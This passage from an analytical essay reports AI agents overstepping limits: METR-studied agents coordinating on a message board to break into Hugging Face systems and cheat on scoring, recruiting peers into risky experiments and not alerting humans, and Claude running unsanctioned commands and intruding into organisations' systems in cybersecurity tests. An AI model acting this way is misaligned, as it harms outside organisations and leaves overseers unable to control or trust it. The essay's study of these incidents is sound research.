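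| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check this sorting closely, but the list doesn't include hostility towards Hugging Face or its staff. The agents were working towards a passing score, and their behaviour looks very like that of Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

Many of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and concluded "We should continue." Over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the shared message board joined in. A search of all the records found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

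A few agents showed restraint. One stayed out of the attack because the attack was malicious. Another kept its stolen access but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked its peers whether it could email a researcher to request data, and a peer forbade it because that would be manipulating a real person. These agents had some aversion to certain means, which occasionally changed what they did but was usually too weak to outweigh the pull of the task.

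The agents were often generous towards one another. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some ruined their own chances in experiments that might help the rest. Chimpanzees and humans also combine loyalty within a group with harm to outsiders. Even within the group, however, agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part in the riskiest experiments.

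The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they mistakenly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so much of the effort that led to the attack went into getting around something that wasn't there. If the agents had known this, they wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face, though they would still have cheated.

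### Unintended actions by Claude

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude ran commands on a server it should not have touched, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

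The company considers them much less severe than several incidents from cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also by Anthropic, covers four in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The intrusions were real, but they provide little evidence of how Claude would treat other organisations' systems if it knew they were real.

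That excuse is weaker for a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. They had also switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its publicly released models.

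### Hostility, task pursuit and error

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cybersecurity incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR's findings are consistent with this. The models' pursuit of their tasks explains most of what happened in both sets of incidents, and error made some of it possible. I see no evidence of hostility in either set.

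Whether aggression played a part depends on the meaning of the word. Breaking into a company's computers to get something resembles proactive aggression, though nobody was physically hurt. The agent that refused to take part had the same kind of task as the others and presumably much the same abilities, but differed in what it was willing to do.

The victims also weren't quite weaker beings, since Hugging Face was able to cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and developers can retrain a model that misbehaves in a test. It is unknown how such agents would treat someone who couldn't lock them out. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training produced this behaviour.

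It is also hard to tell which trait mattered most, because too many things were unusual at once. The agents had impossible tasks, a way to talk to one another and hundreds of peers already misbehaving. OpenAI itself describes the main model involved as "highly-persistent", and this may have contributed, since steering a model towards persistence can make it less deferential. But METR could not run that model, so it couldn't test whether a less persistent one would have stopped. To isolate one trait, researchers could give the same impossible tasks to agents running two versions of a model, one trained to be more averse to breaking in, and count how many of each attacked.

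The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence about their motives, but it may be incomplete, because a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down. People also often misreport their reasons for acting.

The frequency of such behaviour is uncertain. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only the four incidents of that severity, but most of those records probably came from models that could not reach the internet. In the British test, where access was open and the safeguards were off, the behaviour occurred in about one run in five.
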